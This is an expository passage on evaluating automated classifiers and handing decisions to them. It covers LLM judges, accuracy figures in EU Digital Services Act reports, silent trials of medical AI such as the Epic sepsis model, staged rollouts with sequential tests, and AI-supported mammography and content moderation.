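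Having people review more items of the types the judge handles poorly can also help. In Kim's example, a judge rates 500 items of one type, where *R*² is 0.80, and 500 of another, where it is 0.30. The smallest plan that reaches a target of 200 needs 33 human reviews of the first type and 61 of the second, or 94 in total. Reviewing the same share of both types would take about 101, so the saving is modest. A badly chosen split, such as 150 reviews of the first type and 45 of the second, would take more than twice as many reviews as the smallest plan for the same result.

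The table applies these methods to the chatbot example, with 200 randomly chosen human labels and approximate 95% margins.

| Method | Estimated share of harmful answers | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | 14% | about 0.2 |
| Human labels alone | 5% | 3.0 |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 5% | 5.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, simple form | 5% | 4.2 |
| Kim's design with a fitted prediction | 5% | 2.6 |

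The raw rate has the smallest margin of error, but it is the only wrong estimate. Kim's design does best because it can treat a flag as a 32% chance of harm, which is how often this judge's flags are right. The simple form of prediction-powered inference treats a flag as certain harm. Even with Kim's design, the judge saves at most a quarter of the human work, because *R*² is only about 0.25 in this example. All these methods correct the overall rate but don't identify which flagged answers are harmless, so a good estimate doesn't justify letting the judge block answers automatically.

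### Accuracy reports under the Digital Services Act

Platforms in the European Union have to publish some results of this kind. Article 15(1)(e) of the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers automated moderation, and the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists accuracy and rate of error among the items services should report. The largest platforms report twice a year and have to break the figures down by official EU language. A common template now also requires precision and recall (also called sensitivity). The first reports to use it came out in February 2026 and covered July to December 2025.

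Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the overall figures that eight platforms reported about themselves:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
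| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the platforms because they evidently describe different populations. If YouTube's three figures come from one set of items, about 1.1% of those items were violations, and its software caught almost none of them. A program that never flagged anything would have had the same accuracy. TikTok's figures imply a set in which about 96% of items were violations, which can't be a random sample of what people upload. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same items, since a precision of 94% and a recall of 95% would make accuracy at least 89%. They may be averages over separate countries or types of content.

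TikTok's recall figure also calls for caution. According to Social Media Today, TikTok said that its automated systems dealt with 93.8% of all violating content without human review, the same number as its recall. If the two figures are the same measurement, the total presumably includes only violations that TikTok found, so a violation missed by both the software and the staff would not lower the recall. The audit of unflagged posts showed that finding these missed violations is the labor-intensive part of measuring recall.

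The breakdown by language was incomplete. Facebook and Instagram broke their figures down by all 24 official EU languages, but X covered only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest did not report by language or country. Trujillo and colleagues also found that the reports often did not match the EU's database of individual decisions. YouTube reported about 30 million actions that it took on user content on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database had only about 170,000. Because of such mismatches, outsiders cannot be sure which decisions an accuracy figure covers.

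TikTok seems to have changed its measure of automated moderation. In its first DSA report, TikTok (2023) named the outcomes of user appeals as the relevant measure. In the next, it defined accuracy as the share of decisions that it upheld or maintained, and reported 98.6%. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. For the second half, TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions were "confirmed as correct", a figure that Trujillo and colleagues list as precision.

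The drop from 99.2% to 97.6% is therefore not good evidence that moderation got worse. It is also unclear from the phrase "confirmed as correct" whether reviewers relabelled a random sample, how many items they checked, or whether they knew the original decision. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the half-year, 93.8% of them automatically. If the 97.6% figure is right and applies to all automatic removals, about 2.5 million of them were wrong, or nearly 14,000 a day.

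### Appeals as evidence of error

Appeals are a poor substitute for an audit, even though platforms already collect them. Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that they cannot replace a measure of precision, because many people whose posts a platform wrongly removes never appeal, and some groups appeal more than others.

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and 1,000 of the removals are wrong, so its true precision is 90%. One in ten of the wronged users appeals, as do 2% of the users whose posts did break the rules. That makes 100 justified appeals and 180 unjustified ones. Even if the platform decides every appeal correctly, it reverses only 1% of its removals and could report an accuracy of 99%. It also grants 36% of appeals, which makes the system look worse than it is. The platform could raise its reported accuracy just by making appeals harder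 to file.

Davy does think appeals are informative in other ways. In late 2024, Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in a quarter to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that at least some of the extra removals were mistakes. A jump like this is a good reason to start an audit. Appeals to outside bodies can also expose types of error that a platform's own reviewers overlook. Glismann (2026), in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, reports that Appeals Centre Europe, which handles users' disputes with platforms, found the companies' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases. But users chose which cases to bring, so these cases can't establish an error rate.

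In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook asked the company to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such figures. The reply has some merit, because reasonable reviewers disagree, and a company could raise or lower its precision figures by choosing who settles the disputes.

But a platform can report a range. If reviewers check 1,000 removals and find 900 clearly right, 40 clearly wrong and 60 arguable, precision is between 90% and 96%, depending on how one counts the arguable cases. Readers would learn both how often the system is plainly wrong and how vague the policy is. Davy also points out that Facebook already used such measures internally, which weakens the objection. The first harmonised reports include precision and recall, but only for automated decisions, so the platforms have now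 met part of the experts' request.

Outsiders still can't check the figures. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, note that platforms write both their reports and their database entries, so comparing the two can test their consistency but not their accuracy. They propose that regulators and approved researchers use Article 40 of the Digital Services Act to obtain the original content and compare it with the platforms' records. Their plan relies on AI to sort the content by type of violation, and that classifier would also need to be audited. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* describes a meeting on 2 December 2026 where the Commission and the platforms discussed data quality and inconsistencies between the reports and the database.

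Auditors with access could check precision directly without much labour. They would have to label about 900 random decisions to measure a precision of around 97.6% to within one percentage point. A separate check for each of the EU's 24 official languages would take about 21,600 labels in total. Social Media Today puts TikTok's EU moderation staff at 3,738 people in the first half of 2026, so each would have to label about six decisions.

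## Running the classifier silently before it acts

A silent trial, also called shadow mode, runs a classifier on live cases but hides its outputs from the people making the decisions. This shows testers how the classifier performs on live data, which an audit of stored items can't do. The classifier's mistakes harm nobody during the trial, and its outputs can't influence the decisions or labels that testers later compare them with. AI companies can test safety classifiers on live traffic in the same way.

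A sound trial goes roughly like this:

1. The testers fix the version of the classifier, the operating point, the outcome they will measure and the results that would count as a pass.
2. They connect the classifier to the live data it would use in service, and record every output with the time it appeared.
3. They hide the outputs from the people who handle the cases and from anyone who assigns reference labels.
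4. They collect the labels, or wait for the outcomes.
5. They compare the error rates with those from the earlier test, and count missing inputs, late outputs and alerts per day.
6. If the results fall short, they look for the cause, fix it and run the trial again on new cases, or give the classifier up.

How long a trial takes depends mostly on how rare the true cases are. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a month and 30 of them develop the condition. After one month, the other 970 are enough to measure a false positive rate of 10% to within about two percentage points. To measure a sensitivity of 85% to within five points, the testers need about 196 true cases, which would take more than six months to collect.

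Some faults show up only on live data. A hospital's records may list a blood test under the time a nurse drew the blood, say 9:00, although the result arrived at 10:15. In a test on stored data, a classifier making a prediction at 9:30 could use that result, but in live use the result wouldn't have arrived yet, so the classifier's accuracy may fall. Stored data also tend to be more complete than a live record in a patient's first hour. And a test set with extra true cases added is a poor guide to how many alerts a ward will get on an ordinary day.

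### The infant kidney model

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that failed completely on live data. The researchers wanted it to predict, from an infant's first ultrasound scans, whether hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, would need surgery. Some cases clear up on their own, while others involve an obstruction that requires surgery. Doctors usually find out which by repeating the scan every three to six months for several years, sometimes with painful tests that expose the child to radiation.

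Their main measure was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible operating point. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two obstructed kidneys score 0.9 and 0.4, and three unobstructed ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair an obstructed kidney with an unobstructed one, and the obstructed kidney scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

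From August to December 2020, a research team ran the model on scans from clinic visits. The clinicians treated the children as usual, without seeing the predictions. The researchers later recorded which children had been chosen for surgery.

| Test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent dataset | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same dataset, model adjusted for age and side | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
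| Same dataset, image format also corrected | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent dataset, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

On the live images, the model flagged every kidney. The confidence interval for its AUC ran from 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests that it gave nearly every scan the same score. Sensitivity alone would have shown an improvement, from 92% to 100%.

The team found three differences between the old data and the new. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and 42% of their obstructed kidneys were on the right, compared with 36%. The original images were processed JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files, some of them unprocessed. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUC to 0.85, or 0.84 without that adjustment, so the file format explains nearly all of the failure. JPEG compression slightly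 alters an image, and the model had evidently come to depend on those alterations.

The 0.85 is weaker evidence than the 0.91 because the researchers had tried several fixes on the same data before one worked. For the second silent dataset, they retrained the model on all the earlier data and tested it on 711 new kidney scans from 202 children. It caught about 73 of the 75 obstructed kidneys but wrongly flagged about 293 of the other 636, so only about one flag in five was right. The clinicians had asked for a sensitivity of 90% and the model reached about 97%, so a higher threshold for flagging could probably remove some false alarms.

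The 75 obstructed scans came from only 28 children. Kwong and colleagues treated repeat scans of the same child as independent, so their confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Sensitivity was above 90% in every subgroup where they could measure it, but the 100% figure for girls is based on six obstructed scans.

While the model ran silently, the team checked its usability and families' views of it, as well as its accuracy. New users could get a prediction in under a minute. Of 44 families who answered a questionnaire, 68% supported the use of AI in their care. Some of the others feared it would replace contact with the doctor, so the team planned to explain that it wouldn't.

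*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparing the old and new populations before the silent trial could have saved time and resources. It probably could have, if the comparison had included file formats. Comparing only the patients would have pointed to age and side, which turned out to matter little.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is hard to recognise early, and delay in treating it can be fatal. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had adequately tested it.

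Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. They used a definition of sepsis close to that of US health agencies and left out scores that came too late to serve as a warning. The AUC was 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 patients, nearly one in five, and 12% of them had sepsis. Even if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case.

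Doctors had already treated many of the 843 patients the model caught. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. That makes one potentially useful warning for every 38 patients flagged.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the gap between Epic's results and the study's came from the reference labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its model had been trained to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

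Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. They took 77,582 stays at the same medical centre and calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time with an earlier deadline for its scores:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
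| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could reflect a doctor's suspicion. The model also has less information early in a stay, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, a model with an AUC of 0.47 gives doctors no useful warning before they act. Testers running a silent trial therefore need to record when clinicians first suspected the condition and count only the outputs that came earlier.

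*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found much the same in two Houston emergency departments. The model's sensitivity for sepsis within six hours of an alert was 14.7%, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Doctors saw the alerts, so this was not a silent trial, and the alerts may have prompted some of the antibiotics and blood cultures that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

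Results also differed between hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, calculated a pooled AUC of 0.65 for this version of the model, but AUCs at the nine hospitals in one of the studies ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients. A hospital that relied on Epic's figures could not have known where in that range its own AUC would fall.

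The number of alerts is easier to measure than accuracy because testers can count alerts without labels. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts as COVID-19 arrived. Between three weeks before a hospital system's first case and three weeks after, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off after nurses complained. Hospitals could not have predicted this increase from a silent trial that ended in 2019, so they have to keep counting alerts after release.

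### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

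Each health system still had to set its own alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

The new version's scores are also unreliable in the first hour of a visit unless the result of a common blood test is available. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without the test result, who made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases. At the University of Michigan, the excluded share was 30% and the model's sensitivity among the remaining cases was 60%, so it gave a usable warning in only about 42% of all sepsis cases.

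All four health systems were already showing the new version's alerts to staff, while the old version ran silently. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the live alerts could have made the model look more accurate by leading doctors to order more antibiotics and cultures, which count towards the definition of sepsis. The effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch and staff had already been getting alerts from the old version.

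*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) includes data from a period when the new version ran fully silently at three Boston-area hospitals, from mid-August to the end of October 2024. Across 31,951 stays, its AUC was 0.86, its sensitivity was 62% and its precision was 14.5%. If each patient had triggered only one alert, staff would have received about 58 alerts a day across the three hospitals, and eight would have been correct.

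These figures use each patient's highest score, as most studies do. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. This method ignores false alarms more than eight hours before onset. Patients without sepsis also had less time to trigger a false alarm, because their stays were typically under five hours, compared with nearly a week for patients with sepsis.

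Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked, at each hour of each stay, whether the highest score from the previous two hours predicted sepsis in the next eight. The AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. They then simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after one goes off, a common way to spare staff repeated alerts. The AUC fell further, to 0.53, because an early false alarm could mute the alert that came just before sepsis began.

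Wong and colleagues also analysed individual scores and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for predicting sepsis in the next four hours. Their hospitals had tuned the model to local patients, while the Boston hospitals ran Epic's general version. The two teams' methods also differed, so it is unclear how much the tuning helped. A hospital planning a silent trial should apply the alert rules it intends to use, including any muting, because staff will receive only the alerts those rules let through.

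### Current practice and the case for a mandate

Lana Tikhomirov of Adelaide University and her colleagues looked for every published silent trial of medical AI from 2015 to 2025. Their review, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, appeared in *Nature Health* in February 2026. According to the preprint, they found 891 articles in three databases, and 75 qualified.

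Nearly all of the 75 studies reported technical measures such as AUC, precision and recall. Far fewer checked the outputs against what was happening to patients in the clinic, and those that did varied greatly in thoroughness. Calculating an AUC requires labels, so many of the others presumably took theirs from existing records, along with any errors in them. The studies also paid less attention to how staff would use the tool or whether patients and clinicians had a say in it. They used different names for silent trials, and the reviewers found no formal guidelines for conducting one. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) quotes Tikhomirov as saying that some trials used measures with no clinical use and others did the bare minimum.

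The Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), an international group, is writing guidance to fill this gap. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduce the project in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* and argue that silent trials have many uses beyond measuring accuracy. A hospital can use one to choose its thresholds, check data security, see whether the tool fits the working day, test fairness among its own patients and consult those patients. Four people who co-wrote the kidney study also worked on this commentary, including Melissa McCradden, who leads the project.

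McCradden wants silent trials to be a mandatory part of adopting AI in medicine. She argues that many models fail in real use, that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another, and that a silent trial can reveal such failures at low risk to patients. The sepsis results support her point about differences between hospitals, and the kidney model would have been useless even in the clinic it was built for.

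Mandatory silent trials would be harder on small hospitals. Kwong and colleagues say a silent trial needs, among other things, enough patients, AI expertise, data storage and a clinician who can secure funding. A hospital with five sepsis cases a month would take more than three years to collect the 196 cases in the earlier example. Without agreed standards, a hospital could meet the requirement with the kind of bare-minimum trial that Tikhomirov criticises. It might be more practical to require every hospital to check its inputs, missing data and alert volume, which takes weeks, and to let small hospitals pool their cases to measure sensitivity.

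### Reactions and withheld alarms

Nobody reacts to a hidden output, so a silent trial can't show whether doctors would follow a good alert, ignore it after too many false ones, or defer to a bad one. Similarly, a platform that tests a moderation classifier silently can't see how users would change their posts to get around it. Joshi and colleagues argue that accurate predictions help patients only if they change what clinicians do in a way that improves outcomes. Testing this requires staff to act on the outputs, ideally in a randomised trial.

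A silent trial can still set an upper limit on the benefit. In the 2021 Michigan study, 7% of sepsis cases were patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. Even if doctors had responded perfectly to every alert, at most that 7% could have received antibiotics on time instead of late. If that limit is too low to justify the false alarms, the hospital can stop without going on to live alerts.

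During a silent trial, patients may also come to harm that a visible alert could have prevented, if the classifier is right and the doctor is wrong. The usual defence is that patients get the same care as they would without the classifier, and that nobody knows at the start whether its alarms deserve attention. In the kidney trial, for example, doctors would have seen a warning of obstruction for every child if they had been shown the first version's outputs.

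This defence weakens as good results accumulate. A hospital can address this by deciding beforehand how much evidence would end the silent period and having someone outside the clinical team check the results at fixed intervals. The defence also doesn't apply to a hospital that already uses a classifier. Wong and colleagues thought the ideal design was to test both sepsis models silently at the same time, but they couldn't do so because the hospitals depended on the alerts. Such a hospital can leave the old alerts on and run the new version silently beside them, although the old alerts will still affect treatment and therefore the labels.

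Another option is to let an independent clinician see the most extreme scores and step in. The testers would then have to analyse those cases separately, since the classifier had influenced them. This exception seems reasonable for sepsis, where hours matter, but there is much less reason to make it for infants whose doctors will scan them again in a few months anyway.

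## Handing over decisions in stages

After a silent trial, an operator can let the classifier's outputs affect decisions in a small part of the work, then extend its authority as evidence comes in. A staged rollout can also test how people react to the outputs, which a silent trial can't. Before each stage, the operator should write down what it must measure before moving on and what result would return the classifier to an earlier stage. Without this record, a week of poor results is easy to explain away, especially once the staff who used to do the work have left.

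### What to hand over first

A platform can let the classifier decide on 1% of posts, then 10%, then all of them, while people keep reviewing the rest. If the platform chooses the classifier's share at random, a spam wave or a news event affects the classifier's posts and the human-reviewed posts alike, so comparing them is fair. The platform should assign whole accounts instead of single posts, because users may change what they write after a removal.

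Before raising the share, auditors label a random sample from each group and check that the classifier's misses and false alarms are both within their limits. The classifier goes back a stage if its group does worse than the other by more than the margin. But small stages contain few rare cases. If the platform with 1,000 violations per million posts receives a million posts a day, a 1% stage includes about ten violations a day. Even if auditors could find them all, collecting the 196 true cases from the hospital example would take about 20 days. Some problems appear only at full traffic. With a false positive rate of 1%, a 1% stage produces about 100 wrongful removals a day and perhaps ten appeals. At full traffic there would be about 1,000 appeals a day, which could overwhelm a team that easily handled ten.

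Another way is to start with actions that are mild and easy to undo. The classifier might first add a warning to a post, later reduce its reach, then remove posts, and finally close accounts. Under the cost rule, a more harmful action needs a higher cut-off. Before each step, auditors need to measure precision among the items that score above the next action's cut-off, rather than among all items above the current one. They shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as evidence of high precision, because a user whose post loses reach may never find out. The classifier goes back to the milder action if an audit finds precision below the limit or if a backlog stops staff from undoing mistakes quickly.

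An operator can also hand over decisions one type of case at a time, such as by policy area, language or patient group. Each new type needs its own held-out audit, because good results on one type are weak evidence of good results on the next. Qwen3Guard, for example, caught most hateful test posts in English but missed most in Hindi. If the classifier does badly on one type, people can take back those decisions and leave it the others. Software often sorts the cases too, and a post sorted into the wrong category is judged under the wrong rules, so the audit should include sorting errors.

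### Looking at the results every week

A stage usually lasts weeks, and the team in charge will look at the results more than once. If the team applies an ordinary test each time and moves on at the first pass, a bad classifier gets many chances to pass by luck. Suppose the requirement is that at most 5% of flags are wrong. Every week, auditors check 59 new flags, and the classifier advances the first time they find no errors. If exactly 5% of its flags are wrong, it has just under a 5% chance of passing in any given week, but a 39% chance of passing at some point in ten weeks.

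The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of planned looks. With ten weekly looks, the chance of a lucky pass has to be 0.5% at each look, so auditors need 104 flags without an error. This works, but it makes no use of the results from earlier weeks.

A sequential test uses all the results so far and allows the team to look as often as it likes. In a version that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, testers name an error rate they would be happy with, say 1%, and one they would not accept, say 5%. They start with a score of 1 and multiply it after each flag they audit:

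- if the flag was right, by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.042
- if the flag was wrong, by 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 0.2

The score is how many times more likely the results are if the error rate is 1% than if it is 5%. The classifier advances when the score reaches 20 and goes back when it falls to 0.05. If the true error rate is 5% or more, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks it.

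With no errors, the classifier needs 73 correct flags to advance, 14 more than in the single test. Each error adds about 39 to that number, and two errors among the first seven flags send the classifier back. Sending it back could reasonably take less evidence than this, since a false alarm only causes a delay. After one very serious error, such as an alert system that stops running overnight, nobody should wait for a statistical test. If anyone changes the classifier, the score must restart from 1, because the earlier flags came from a different system.

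### Handing over the confident cases

Many operators would like to automate the cases where the classifier is confident and leave the rest to people. They then have to decide how confident is confident enough. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, solve this for judges that compare two chatbot answers or two summaries. The judge gives a verdict with a confidence score. If the score is below a cut-off, λ, the judge abstains, and the case can go to a stronger model or a person. To set λ:

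1. Testers collect a calibration set of items with human verdicts, typically 500 in the paper's experiments. They choose the share of disagreements they will tolerate, *α*, and the risk they will accept of setting the cut-off too low, *δ*.
2. They start with a very high cut-off and look only at the items above it.
3. They count how often the judge disagrees with the human majority on those items, and calculate an upper confidence bound for the true rate of disagreement.
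4. If the bound is no higher than *α*, they lower the cut-off a little and repeat. They stop at the first failure and use the last cut-off that passed.

Here is a made-up example with 500 items, where *α* and *δ* are both 10%:

| Cut-off | Items above it | Disagreements | Measured rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 0.90 | 150 | 8 | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| 0.80 | 260 | 20 | 7.7% | 10.3% |

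The testers would use 0.90, and the judge would decide 30% of cases. At 0.80, the measured rate is below 10%, but the sample doesn't rule out a true rate above 10%.

The testers can try many cut-offs without the problem of repeated looks because they fix the order beforehand and stop at the first failure. They can end up with a cut-off that is too low only if the first such cut-off they test passes, which has at most a 10% chance of happening. This assumes that disagreement rises as the cut-off falls, which is usually roughly true. They would lose this protection if they recalibrated every week and kept the most favourable result.

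With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the method guarantees that:

P(judge agrees with the human majority, given confidence of at least λ) ≥ 1 − *α*

The guarantee covers agreement with human labels, so it is only as good as those labels. It is also an average over every case the judge decides. In the example, lowering the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.80 adds 110 items with 12 disagreements, a rate of 10.9%, which the average partly hides. An operator that extends a classifier's authority by lowering the cut-off should check the newly added items separately, and also check each language or patient group. The guarantee also does not separate misses from false alarms.

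The judge can decide more cases when its confidence scores are better. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo's own probabilities were off by about 22 percentage points on average, nearly always because they were too high. They cut the error to about 10 points by showing the model a few examples of each of five annotators' choices, asking it for a verdict in each annotator's style, and averaging the answers. They also saved money by starting with a small model and passing a case to a larger one only when the smaller one wasn't confident.

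With a target of 90% agreement on pairs of summaries, the method decided 56% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Trusting GPT-4-turbo whenever its stated probability was at least 90% decided 90% of cases but met the target in only 42% of splits. Choosing GPT-4-turbo's cut-off by the measured rate, without the upper bound, met the target in 48%, so the bound is worth using even though it leaves more cases undecided.

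The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration set. When the researchers calibrated on answers from some chatbots and judged answers from others, the target was still met in more than 90% of runs. Cases in live moderation can change more abruptly, so operators still need to audit a random sample of automatic decisions and restore a higher cut-off if the error rate exceeds *α*. A sudden rise in abstentions is a useful early warning because operators can detect it without labelling any cases.

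People will be left with the harder cases. Human annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time on the items the method decided and 82% of the time on the ones it passed over. An operator that plans staffing from reviewers' past speed and accuracy will probably overestimate both.

### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised test of a partial handover. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the new process, AI sent some mammograms to one radiologist and others to two, and also helped the radiologists detect cancers. AI could replace the second radiologist, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

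Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one process or the other. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the group with AI and 52,872 in the group without. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one, and which include the cancers that a careless handover would miss.

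| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial had a non-inferiority design because the expected benefit was less work for radiologists, and the researchers needed to know whether the new process would miss more cancers. They set the margin at 20%, so the process would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times the standard one. The measured ratio was 0.88, or 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.2, so the process passed, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on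 the full results.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit of AI. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and the sensitivities imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. AI-supported screening therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that a later screening would have found, or that would never have caused harm. But sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to where they began, and the AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48). This suggests that at least some of the earlier diagnoses mattered, though the trial was too small to confirm it.

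Passing this gate justifies only the process the researchers tested, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram. A clinic that wanted AI to clear low-risk mammograms alone would need new evidence. The method is also slow, as nearly five years passed between the first enrolment and the main result. A clinic may well have changed its software by then. A social media platform could run a similar trial much faster by randomly assigning accounts, since experts can judge a removed post in minutes.

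### The sudden switch of 2020

The pandemic forced large platforms to skip the stages. In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home and let software remove more videos without human review. It generally did not give channels a penalty strike for these removals, which made them less severe.

From April to June 2020, YouTube removed about 11.4 million videos, up from 6.1 million in the previous three months. Reinstatements after appeal almost quadrupled, from about 41,000 to about 161,000, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about a quarter to a half. The reinstated videos were only 1.4% of removals, but the true error rate was probably higher because appeals understate errors. YouTube had no randomly chosen group still under the old process, so we can't use these figures to separate the software's errors from changes in what people uploaded. YouTube gave human reviewers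 a larger role again later that year.

Facebook made a similar change that month and warned that nobody would review some of the content users reported. Three years later, it was still not fully reviewing all of these reports, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023). An emergency measure, like a planned stage, needs conditions for ending it.

### Meta's change in 2026

Meta's more recent move to AI moderation began with a limited task. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* describes how the company used large language models to take posts out of review queues when it was sure the posts broke no rules. This spared reviewers some work, but any violation the models cleared would have been hard to find afterwards.

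In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced systems over the next few years, each one only after it had consistently done better than current methods. As well as comparing the systems with its most experienced reviewers, Meta promised to move to "AI-first enforcement" only when the technology had won in all its tests. The early results were promising:

- The AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with a rate of mistakes more than 60% lower.
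- It stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.
- User reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%.
- Views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

The company kept people in charge of reports to the police and of the final decision when a user appealed against losing an account. This is sensible because both decisions can seriously harm the person concerned.

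The rollout then seems to have gone quickly. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report from June, says that language models had already replaced half of human review requests and that Meta planned for them to handle nine in ten tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) attributes the plans to four people familiar with the matter, so the one-half figure is unofficial. It also covers only requests that would have gone to human reviewers, and much of Meta's moderation was already automatic.

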